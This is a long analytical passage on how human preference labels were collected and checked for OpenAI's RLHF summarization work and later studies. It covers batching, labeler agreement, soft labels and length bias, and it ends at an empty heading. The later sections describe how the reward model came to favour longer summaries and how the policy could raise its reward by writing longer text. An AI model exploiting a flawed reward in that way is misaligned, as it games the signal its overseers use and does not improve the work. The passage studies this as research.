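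The check is also weak at detecting carelessness. In the final evaluations, a supervised model ten times the size of OpenAI's smaller policy beat the references 43% of the time. If the baseline in the check had a similar rate and a quarter of all choices became random, the overall rate would rise only from 43% to just under 45%, because random choices favor each side half the time. That change would be hard to see, even though the damage to the labels would be serious. The check would be more sensitive with a baseline that lost more often.

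The baseline also changed between rounds. In the training data, labelers compared the references with the 750-million-parameter baseline only in the first round, and with newer baselines after that. Unless OpenAI repeated the older comparisons and left them out of the training data, the rate could have stayed constant across rounds because a better baseline and stricter labelers canceled each other out. Baseline summaries also could not show whether labelers had changed how they judged the features that only reinforcement learning produced.

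### What else changed between 2019 and 2020

The move to batches coincided with many other changes to the project, and OpenAI did not test them one at a time.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policies | GPT-2 | Supervised baseline |
| Labeler's choice | Best of four summaries | Better of two |
| Value function | Shared a network with the policy | Separate network |
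| KL penalty strength on Reddit posts | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Policy training | 2 million episodes | 1 million episodes |
| Summary length | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
| Labelers | Hired and supervised through Scale AI | Trained by OpenAI, with detailed instructions and regular feedback |

Several of these changes, such as the separate value network, could have improved the summaries even if labels had arrived on the same schedule. When the value function and the policy share a network, training the value function can damage the policy early on, because updates that improve the estimate of future reward also change the parameters that produce the text. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks to prevent this, and initialized the value function from the trained reward model.

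Starting from a supervised baseline best explains the drop in copying. When Ziegler and colleagues started a model this way, it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, even though its labels arrived continuously. Batches therefore weren't necessary to remove most of the copying.

The 2019 model was often inaccurate, and it's hard to say why the 2020 models did better. Size contributed, because the 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one under the same labeling procedure. But the smaller policy was less than twice the size of the 2019 model, and labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written references.

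We can't tell from the win rates in the 2019 and 2020 projects how much each change contributed, because the references, the length limits and the labelers' standards had all changed. The 2019 model, which mostly copied from its source text, beat the references more often than the 2020 policies did, even though the 2020 policies were far better.

Stiennon and colleagues credit the improvement in their labels to the move to batches and closer contact with labelers. Batches made closer contact easier by giving researchers time to discuss difficult comparisons and correct labelers before using the labels. But OpenAI could also have supervised labelers closely without batches, by training them first and then running a slower online system.

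Collecting labels in batches from the 2019 labelers and online from the 2020 labelers would have separated these effects, but neither experiment was run. The evidence shows only that batching made careful supervision easier and gave the reward model labels on newer policies, and nobody knows how much of the improvement in the summaries came from either.

### Updating the data with human labels

The strongest later evidence with human labels comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure called "iterated online RLHF". Despite the name, the labels are collected in batches, with crowdworkers comparing answers from the best policy so far. The researchers note that their use of "online" is unusual because they train a new model at each iteration.

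Anthropic was concerned about the same weakness that OpenAI's final round had. Its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data, and a newer policy would supply more high-scoring answers. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so labels from one policy could cover too narrow a range. Anthropic therefore collected comparisons from several policies at once, including snapshots from different points in training.

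Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones trained on a fixed dataset, but that first comparison had confounds similar to OpenAI's. The newer policies had about 20% more training data and better training settings, and their reward model could process longer conversations.

Anthropic then ran the controlled test that OpenAI had not run. It trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings but different reward models. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original models. The other was trained on the same number, divided evenly among the original models, best-of-N sampling and the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so for the same amount of data, labels on newer answers were more useful.

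The datasets were the same size, but collecting comparisons of the newer policies' answers took more labels overall, because Anthropic first had to train those policies on earlier labels. A team limited to 44,000 labels in total would have had to train its intermediate policies on less data, and would probably have collected its later labels on weaker answers. Anthropic also did only one run for each dataset, and neither run used continuous collection. The experiment supports collecting labels in batches rather than relying on a fixed dataset, but it cannot show whether batches are better or worse than updates during training.

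Anthropic's final reward model was also less accurate on newer policies. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the original models, 70% from best-of-N sampling and 67% from the newer policies. It had trained on labels from all three sources, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Better answers are probably harder for both people and reward models to tell apart, as OpenAI's own agreement rates suggested.

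### New samples and new labels

Much of the later research on "online" training does not collect new labels from people. It uses a fixed model to judge answers and varies whether the policy learns from its own current answers or from an old set.

The version closest to OpenAI's project uses OpenAI's own comparisons. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on that dataset and three others. They then treated this model's preferences as correct and used it to relabel the original pairs. In the offline condition, the policy learned directly from the relabeled pairs. In the online condition, a 770-million-parameter model learned from the same pairs and then judged the policy's new answers throughout its training.

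Online training produced better policies at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, especially on OpenAI's summaries. OpenAI's 2020 method counts as online in this comparison because PPO generated new summaries throughout each round, even though the reward model stayed fixed. Both conditions started from the same labels, so the result supports using PPO between batches but does not show how often a team should collect new human labels.

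Tang and colleagues also tested whether online training did better because its policy had trained on a wider range of answers. They saved everything the online policy had generated, shuffled it, and trained another policy on it offline. On most datasets this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it had trained on the same answers as the online policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but beyond some point performance fell sharply. A policy can evidently learn from slightly old samples, as long as they aren't too different from what it currently generates.

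A new policy trained offline entirely on pairs of answers from the final online policy improved only slightly on its supervised starting point, even though the online policy was very good. Data close to the starting policy worked better. This is a reason to be cautious about discarding the early rounds of a batched dataset, although the offline policy learned directly from the pairs and the result might differ for a separate reward model.

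The experiment also reproduced the problem of the last round in a simpler setting. The smaller model's judgments matched the 11-billion-parameter model's less and less as the policy moved away from the original pairs. Since no people were involved, labeler fatigue and changing standards cannot explain the decline. Later pairs may still have been harder to judge because the policy's answers had become more alike.

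Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasional updates to the answer-generating model could match constant ones, but some of their results suggest limits. On open-ended instructions, updating it every 100 steps made training too unstable, though the same interval had worked well on math. On one set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the policy scored 50.4 with updates at every step, 49.8 with updates every 5 steps, 43.0 with updates every 10 steps, and 38.2 with none. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, updates every 10 steps scored almost the same as constant updates, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

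A reward model that isn't retrained can also keep rewarding the same mistake. In the open-ended experiments, answers generally became longer when the policy learned from its newer samples, because the reward model scored longer answers higher. More samples from the current policy could not correct this. People would have had to compare the longer answers and choose shorter ones when the extra text added nothing, and the researchers would then have had to retrain the reward model.

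An automatic judge can supply new labels at every training step if it costs little enough to run. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose between two answers from the current policy throughout training, with no separate reward model. They could change which answers the judge preferred by rewriting its instructions. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policies to versions trained on fixed data about 66% of the time on average.

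### How many labels better timing can save

Asghari and colleagues reported the largest saving in labels, matching offline training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, but they used continuous updates and a method for picking informative pairs. Their batched version updated its policy after every 25,600 choices. Until the first update it was the same as offline collection, so it could not have saved any labels within the first 20,000. On the same schedule, OpenAI's entire 2020 dataset would have lasted about two and a half rounds.

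The researchers' method for picking pairs could also work in batches. For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen answers. The researchers attached a hundred small networks to the reward model, each of which predicted which answer in a pair would win. They then asked for a label on the pair where these predictions varied most.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least varied pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most varied was "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing the first two would teach the reward model almost nothing about the task. OpenAI's 2020 labelers judged 26,831 pairs in which both summaries came from the same model, and some of those pairs were probably nearly as uninformative. Picking pairs by how much they vary might have saved more labels than changing the timing of the rounds.

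The researchers' larger projection is much less certain. They fitted curves to their results and estimated that a million choices collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. The experiments stopped at around 200,000 choices, so both numbers are well beyond what they tested.

The researchers simulated human labelers with a reward model trained on real human feedback. They built it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the nine-billion-parameter policy. The simulated labeler imitated one kind of human inconsistency: if the reward model gave an answer a 70% chance of winning, the labeler chose that answer only 70% of the time. But the underlying preferences never changed, and the same model also evaluated the final policies. The measured improvement is therefore an improvement in that model's scores, and people might have seen less improvement.

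Researchers have also tried to get more out of each judgment by asking for written criticism as well as a score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests this on plans for AI alignment experiments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the plans and is also the inexpensive reward model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acts as the expert and gives the reward model written feedback. The lower reference point is training on Haiku's own grades, and the upper one is training directly on the expert's scores. The researchers measure how much of the difference a method recovers and how many expert judgments it needs.

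Cost is a major reason that AI models so often provide labels in place of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, estimates that getting the most from human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. This requires repeated rounds of training, detailed instructions, and either a data-labeling company or a large group of hired labelers. Many teams new to the method skip this and use labels from AI models or an existing reward model. According to the book, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data and its collection methods.

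## How labelers were trained and what their agreement showed

For the 2020 project, OpenAI's researchers trained and supervised the labelers themselves. They hired people through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Lionbridge and Scale AI, the 2019 supplier. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 labelers in the resulting dataset. The procedure became stricter during the project, so the first two rounds, which supplied 65% of the comparisons, probably had looser checks than the later ones.

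### From the researchers' choices to the labelers'

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same comparisons, discussed disagreements with them, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The 2019 instructions had been only a few lines long, but the new ones covered six qualities: essence (whether the summary represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Qualities near the top of the list counted for more, but there was no rule for trading one against another, and labelers had to learn how to do this "through practice and feedback".

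New labelers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, though Stiennon and colleagues do not give either threshold. Because labelers had to agree with the researchers to get the job, some of the high agreement OpenAI later measured came from selection.

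The main labeling took place on a website OpenAI built for the project. Before seeing the post, a labeler read the summaries and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which the researchers call a naive interpretation. Writing this first exposes gaps in a summary that someone who had just read the post could fill in without noticing.

One comparison, which OpenAI picked at random as an example, is about a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas. The only product that has worked is Comfortis, and the assistant is worried about its side effects. According to one summary, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis". A labeler who read only that summary would write that Comfortis had stopped working, then find the opposite in the post. The other summary is also misleading, since it begins with the claim that nothing has worked. Both came from the larger final policy,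 and it isn't obvious which is better.

After reading the post, the labeler compared two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's loss used only which summary the labeler preferred. For each labeler, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. To pick the best of several reward models, they tested them only on validation labels above that level.

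Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to measure how often labelers agreed, and showed labelers the cases where they disagreed. The researchers also occasionally answered questions themselves and measured how often each labeler's answers matched their own.

OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, not by the comparison, so they had less to gain from the kind of shortcut the 2019 team suspected. Labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler by video call. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

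Labeling was slow. The training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time, which is nearly two minutes per comparison even if the total was only 2,000 hours.

### How often people chose the same summary

OpenAI's main agreement figures come from pairs of summaries generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, because the researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% ± 2% of these pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% ± 4%. The ranges are one standard error, and random choices would give 50% agreement. The table lists the paper's other agreement figures.

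| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the smaller supervised baseline | 77% ± 2 | 73% ± 4 | 69% ± 2 |
| Whole training set | 73% ± 3 | – | 72% |
| Final evaluation of the main models | 73% ± 3 | – | 73% ± 2 |
| Hardest pairs | about 65% (least proficient labelers) | about 65% | – |
| Easiest pairs | about 85% (most proficient labelers) | about 80% | – |
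| After researchers discussed the pairs | – | about 95% | – |

The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled with a lot of randomness from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. The easiest were between a summary from a supervised baseline and the reference summary.

The gap of 4 percentage points in the first row is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't establish that labelers predicted a researcher's choice better than another researcher could. The 77% agreement between labelers and researchers is also higher than the other two figures in that row imply. If everyone had judged the same pairs independently, 73% agreement among researchers and 69% among labelers would put agreement between the two groups at about 71% at most. The 77% may come from an easier mix of pairs or from better labelers than average, although sampling error could account for some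 of the difference. The 73% for the whole training set, which weights labelers by how much they produced, better describes the data that the reward models learned from.

The researchers agreed 95% of the time after discussion, which suggests that when they first disagreed, one of them had often missed a detail or given too much weight to a small fault. Discussion would have changed little if they had held fixed and incompatible ideas of a good summary. But colleagues can also talk each other into a wrong answer, so 95% agreement does not mean that 95% of the choices were right.

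### Why OpenAI collected one vote per pair

Several labelers' votes on the same pair of summaries give a more reliable answer than one labeler's. On the part of the training set with enough repeated labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed 77% of the time.

That gain is smaller than simple arithmetic predicts. If each labeler independently matched the researcher with probability p = 0.72, the majority of three would match with probability

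$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.81$$

Labelers' disagreements with the researchers were therefore not independent of one another. Some pairs are hard for everyone, and when a researcher makes a careless choice, all three labelers may rightly reject it. If labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not, that would also make their disagreements correlated, and adding more votes could not remove the disagreement it caused.

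Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one vote per pair so they could label as many pairs as possible. With the same number of votes, three per pair would have covered only a third as many pairs. In their experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, cutting the data to a third would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting any benefit from cleaner labels. The researchers do not report testing this tradeoff directly.

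Single votes work better than their 72% agreement might suggest because a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons, and independent mistakes partly cancel out. The larger reward model, trained mostly on single votes, agreed with researchers 78% ± 4% of the time on pairs from the smaller baseline, about as often as an individual labeler did. A majority of at least three labelers agreed with researchers 84% ± 3% of the time.

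The researchers also tried removing low-confidence labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate, even though these labels were less useful than high-confidence ones. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. Even a labeler who picks the better summary only 65% of the time is right nearly twice as often as wrong. Low-confidence choices are also likely to involve summaries of similar quality, which the reward model must be able to tell apart when it is used to train a policy.

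### How much agreement improved after 2019

The 2019 labelers chose among four summaries, so random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. One way to compare the two projects is to calculate how far agreement rose above chance, as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Labelers and researchers in 2020 agreed 77% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance was (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues reported 38% agreement between an author and a labeler on Reddit posts, against 25% expected by chance, which gives (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.17.

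| Who chose | Corrected agreement, 2019 | Corrected agreement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Researchers agreed with one another about as much as before, at around 0.47 in both projects, so summarization had not become a much clearer task. But the labelers' choices matched the researchers' much more closely in 2020. In 2019 labelers seemed to agree more with one another than with the researchers, while in 2020 they agreed more with the researchers. The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% agreement between researchers and labelers, which would put the starting point at 0.28 and still leave a large improvement.

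The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 2019 summaries came from GPT-2 without further training, and the 2020 summaries came from a supervised baseline, so one set may have been easier to judge. OpenAI also left out the 2020 comparisons in which either person was indifferent, whereas the 2019 labelers had to pick a winner. If one pair in ten had been a tie and people had guessed, the 77% would have fallen to about 74% and the corrected figure to 0.49.

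The formula also assumes that people either know the answer or guess among all the options. Suppose two people can both rule out the same two of four summaries and then guess between the remaining two. They agree half the time and get a corrected score of 0.33. If they had seen only the remaining two summaries, they would have agreed just as often, but their corrected score would have been zero. Scores from four-way and two-way choices are therefore only roughly comparable. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a rise from 0.17 to 0.54.

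### Agreement on the policy's own summaries

Agreement matters most on pairs of summaries from the policy being trained, because PPO depends on ranking them correctly. For the larger models, OpenAI's labelers agreed least on these pairs.

| Both summaries from | Two labelers | A labeler and the majority of other labelers | A labeler and the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
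| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Final 6.7-billion-parameter policy | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

If all pairs were equally hard and labelers made independent mistakes, 70.8% agreement would mean that each labeler picked the generally preferred summary 82% of the time. At 60.4% agreement, which is only 0.21 after correcting for chance, that figure would fall to 73%, so more than a quarter of individual votes would go against the general preference.

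Few pairs from the final policy had more than one vote, so the 60.4% is imprecise. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 72%, so on these votes alone the fall could be chance. Two other results make a real fall more likely. The reward model's agreement with labelers, which has a much smaller error, dropped by about 7 points between the larger baseline and the final policy. The researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on pairs from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning.

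One explanation is that two summaries from a good policy are often about equally good, so a wrong label would do little harm. Another possibility is that the summaries still differed in quality but labelers could no longer reliably tell which was better. Optimization would then continue on an increasingly weak signal.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelers' choices between two summaries from the same policy were more or less one-sided than the summaries' estimated quality implied. The researchers used all 177,467 comparisons that OpenAI released, including its validation and evaluation data, and estimated each summary's quality from every comparison on the same post. At first the choices looked slightly more one-sided, with a fitted rate of about 73% where the estimates implied a 70% preference. But the effect almost vanished when the researchers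 analyzed the training and validation data separately. Labelers had also reported less confidence on these pairs than the estimates predicted. The researchers consider the result inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether a reward model should treat a score gap between two summaries from the same policy in the same way as a gap between summaries from different sources.

### Close calls and conflicting priorities

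Two people can disagree about which summary is better because the two are about equally good, or because each is better in a different way. OpenAI's data has clear examples of both.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example of the former. The writer of one post is planning a road trip across the United States. In both summaries, the writer asks whether to revisit places from childhood or see new ones, and in one the writer also asks about the best route. Of 22 labelers, 11 chose each summary. For another pair, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

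The conflict of priorities is clearer in a post from a woman about to shop for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that trying on dresses will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law, who might take offense. She is also having trouble organizing her bridesmaids. One summary covers her doubts about whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. The other mentions only her fear of becoming a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law.

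The longer summary covers more of the post but wrongly says that the poster doubts whether to try on dresses. The shorter one is accurate but leaves out most of what is troubling her. Four labelers chose the longer summary and three chose the shorter. OpenAI picked this example from ten disputed pairs because it showed the conflict between coverage and accuracy well, so it is not evidence of how common such conflicts are.

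The instructions put essence above accuracy, which favors the longer summary. But they let labelers judge how much more essence should count, so the three who chose the accurate summary were not necessarily careless. If OpenAI had collected only one vote, as it usually did, the reward model would have learned from whichever of the seven people happened to get the question. Its training data would have shown a preference for one summary, with no sign that the labelers were almost evenly split.

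Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement between labelers mostly reflects the difference in quality between two summaries. If so, a team that tries to maximize agreement will end up with easy comparisons, from which a reward model can learn only superficial differences. To test this, they took the pairs in OpenAI's data that had more than one vote and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

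On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement range was clearly the worst. The second result is unsurprising, because the label on a pair split 11–11 is effectively random. The comparison with the high-agreement set is more interesting. The next table gives the correlation between each reward model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries, using the most accurate version of each model.

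| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement model was best at recognizing factually consistent summaries. The balanced model was much worse at this, but better at judging whether a summary was well organized and contained the important content. Choosing comparisons by agreement therefore affected which qualities the reward model learned to recognize.

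These differences call for some caution. The random and balanced sets contained a similar range of agreement, yet the two models' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, a gap that agreement alone can hardly explain. Gooding and Mansoor also trained small summarization models against each reward model. The balanced one again gave the best results, but they scored the summaries with ROUGE, which is a poor guide to what people prefer. Their results still support OpenAI's finding that removing uncertain labels is usually a mistake, but agreement also matters, since the low-agreement data gave the worst results throughout.

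### What high agreement cannot show

A labeler and a researcher who choose the same summary may both be wrong. Suppose a summary adds a plausible detail that is not in the post, and nine in ten readers miss it. Labelers and researchers will mostly agree about that summary, and the reward model will learn not to penalize such details. More votes, or more labeler training by the same researchers, would not expose the error.

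An outside check could measure the errors that labelers and researchers shared. For example, someone could answer questions about the post after reading only the summary, and a second person could compare the answers with the original. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper reports a test like this, so the size of these errors is unknown.

The same problem affects the final results. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose choices trained it, and in 2020 OpenAI again judged its policies with labelers it had trained for the purpose. The researchers checked those labelers' choices against their own, which reduces the risk that the policies exploited a shortcut only the labelers used, but not the risk from habits the two groups shared.

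The project treated the researchers' judgment as correct, so a careful labeler who consistently preferred shorter summaries, or who thought accuracy should always come first, would have lowered the agreement rate. The people who wrote the Reddit posts knew what mattered to them, but had no say beyond writing the reference summaries.

Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary demographic survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Stiennon and colleagues think deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward. But they write that for tasks where people disagree about the right behavior, researchers' labels are probably unsuitable as a "gold standard", and that members of the affected groups should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

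Labelers agreed about as often in OpenAI's next large project, which involved a much broader task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a group of models trained to carry out written requests. The labelers who produced the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. Screening was evidently not necessary for high agreement, though it may have improved the labels in other ways.

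The InstructGPT researchers also tested whether their reward models had learned the preferences of particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% ± 0.9% of the choices by labelers they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% ± 0.4% for labelers in the training groups, so most of what they had learned carried over to new labelers. But all the labelers had the same employer and similar instructions, so the test is weak evidence about anyone else.

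### Training on disagreement

Later researchers have increasingly treated disagreement as information about a comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from underspecified requests or differences in response style. The paper concludes that treating disagreement as simple noise, as standard reward models do, is wrong for much of this data. The wedding-dress example fits that account, since OpenAI had not specified how much coverage should outweigh a small inaccuracy.

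One response is to train on the proportion of votes, called a soft label, in place of a single winner. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this in data labeling generally, on the grounds that the spread of votes is a better estimate of what people think than any one person's vote. For a reward model, let d be the score gap between two summaries and q the share of labelers who chose the one that d favors when it is positive. The loss becomes

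$$\text{loss} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

which is lowest when d = log(q / (1 − q)). For the longer wedding-dress summary, q is 4/7 and the best gap is log(4/3), or about 0.29. If the researchers kept only the majority's choice, q would be 1, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

Entering all seven votes as separate comparisons gives the same average loss as the soft label. Soft labels therefore improve on a majority vote, but they add nothing for a team that already trains on every vote. A team with one vote per pair, as OpenAI usually had, can get a similar effect only by averaging over many comparable pairs.

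More recent work has applied soft labels directly to reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts four preference datasets to soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each side in the datasets with human votes. The datasets differ widely in how evenly the votes split, so a method that suits one may not suit another.

Even with soft labels, a single score cannot distinguish indifference from opposing priorities. The road-trip pair and the wedding-dress pair both end up with score gaps close to zero, although labelers were indifferent between similar summaries in one case and may have held opposing priorities in the other. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who cast each vote.

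Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use that information. Their method learns a small number of basic reward functions, which everyone shares, and a set of weights for each person:

$$r_i(x, y) = w_{i,1}R_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{i,B}R_B(x, y)$$

Here B is the number of basic functions, and person i's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one function measures accuracy and another measures coverage. The longer wedding-dress summary might score 1 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, and the shorter one 3 for accuracy and 1 for coverage. If a labeler gives coverage a weight of 0.6, the longer summary scores 2.2 overall and the shorter one 1.8, which predicts a 60% chance that the labeler will choose the longer one. If another labeler gives coverage a weight of 0.4, the predicted chance is 40%. An ordinary reward model trained equally on both labelers would predict 50% for each.

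In practice, training produces the basic functions, and they need not correspond to anything as clear as accuracy. For a new person, Bose and colleagues keep the functions fixed and learn only the weights, which takes few comparisons. OpenAI's released data suits this kind of model because it records which labeler made each choice.

Even if OpenAI knew each labeler's priorities, it would have to choose a single set of weights to build one summarization policy for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Averaging is hardest to defend when the disagreement is about principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental health experts whose ratings differed because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

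According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a label can carry a strong signal when the labeler has a stable preference, a partial signal when the preference depends on how the question is put, or no signal when the labeler had no preference before being asked. OpenAI's 9-point scale let labelers report weak preferences, but OpenAI weighted hesitant and confident choices equally when training its reward model.

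## Which wrong preferences survived the quality control

Even with careful supervision, a policy can learn a wrong preference, either because labelers chose the worse summaries or because the reward model inferred the wrong rule from good choices. Training labelers more carefully does little to fix the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues published enough judgments by labelers and reward models on the same kinds of summaries to separate the two errors, at least roughly.

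### How much of the improvement was length

OpenAI's policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries within it. This preference isn't necessarily wrong, since covering more of a post's important information usually takes more words. Labelers rated the policies above the supervised baselines on every quality they scored, especially coverage. The instructions included conciseness, but listed it fifth of six qualities. The researchers acknowledge that how to trade length against coverage is partly arbitrary.

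To estimate how much the extra length had helped, they fitted a logistic regression to labelers' choices, using the identity of each policy and the log of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols, the chance that a labeler prefers a summary from policy A to one from policy B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}\right)$$

Here q is a fitted strength for each policy, and γ measures how much labelers favor extra length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the logarithm zero and leaves only the difference in strength, which gives the length-controlled preference.

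The larger policy's summaries beat the reference summaries about 70% of the time before the adjustment for length and about 65% after it. If the policy's summaries were 20% longer than the references, the 5-point drop would imply a γ of about 1.25. With that γ, a summary twice as long as an otherwise equal one would win about 70% of the time.

Length mattered more in the comparison with supervised training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, it explains about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised baseline. The policy did better than the baseline at every summary length the researchers examined, so it had learned to do more than write longer summaries.

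The estimate of a third assumes that extra length helps every model equally, but ratings of news summaries suggest that it doesn't. When the researchers applied their Reddit-trained models to news articles, the larger policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and a quality rating of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 127 characters and 4.41 for the supervised baseline. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for the baseline and 0.87 points higher for the policy. The policy's 48 extra characters therefore account for about a fifth of the difference in quality at the baseline's rate, or half at its own.

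The adjustment for length may also remove some real improvement, since the extra words can make a summary better. It corrects only the evaluation. The reward model still gave longer summaries higher scores, and the policy was trained on those scores.

Researchers still use this kind of control. Arena-Hard-v2, a test for chat models, fits each model's strength together with the relative length of its responses, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026).

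### Whether labelers or reward models favored length

The table shows how often labelers and reward models preferred the longer of two summaries from the same model, with standard errors. Because both summaries come from the same model, differences between models can't explain why people choose the longer one.

| Both summaries from | Labelers | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
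| 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 52.6% ± 2.3 | 54.3% ± 2.3 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 59.5% ± 1.2 | 60.3% ± 1.1 |
| Final 6.7-billion-parameter policy | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 62.0% ± 2.1 | 59.8% ± 2.2 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries | 62.4% ± 1.4 | 60.6% ± 1.3 | 64.7% ± 1.4 |

Labelers only slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers did too, choosing the longer summary 55.5% ± 4.3 of the time on pairs from the smaller baseline, so there is no sign that labelers alone used length as a shortcut.

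On pairs from the larger baseline, the larger reward model scored the longer summary higher about 3 percentage points more often than labelers chose it, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a gap could appear even if the reward model predicted labelers' choices as well as possible. Suppose labelers chose the longer of any two summaries 57% of the time, and nothing else about the summaries affected their choices. The best possible reward model would predict a 57% chance that labelers would choose the longer summary in every pair, so it would always give the longer one a higher score.

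Majority votes are less random and would be a fairer comparison, but OpenAI had too few of them. The majority chose the longer summary 55% ± 5 of the time on pairs from the larger baseline and 80% ± 9 on pairs from the final policy.

Training has the same effect on the policy in either case. A labeler who mildly prefers longer summaries will still often choose the shorter one. But the reward model learns to score longer summaries slightly higher with some consistency, so PPO can raise the score on almost every post by making the summary longer.

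### Edits that made summaries shorter

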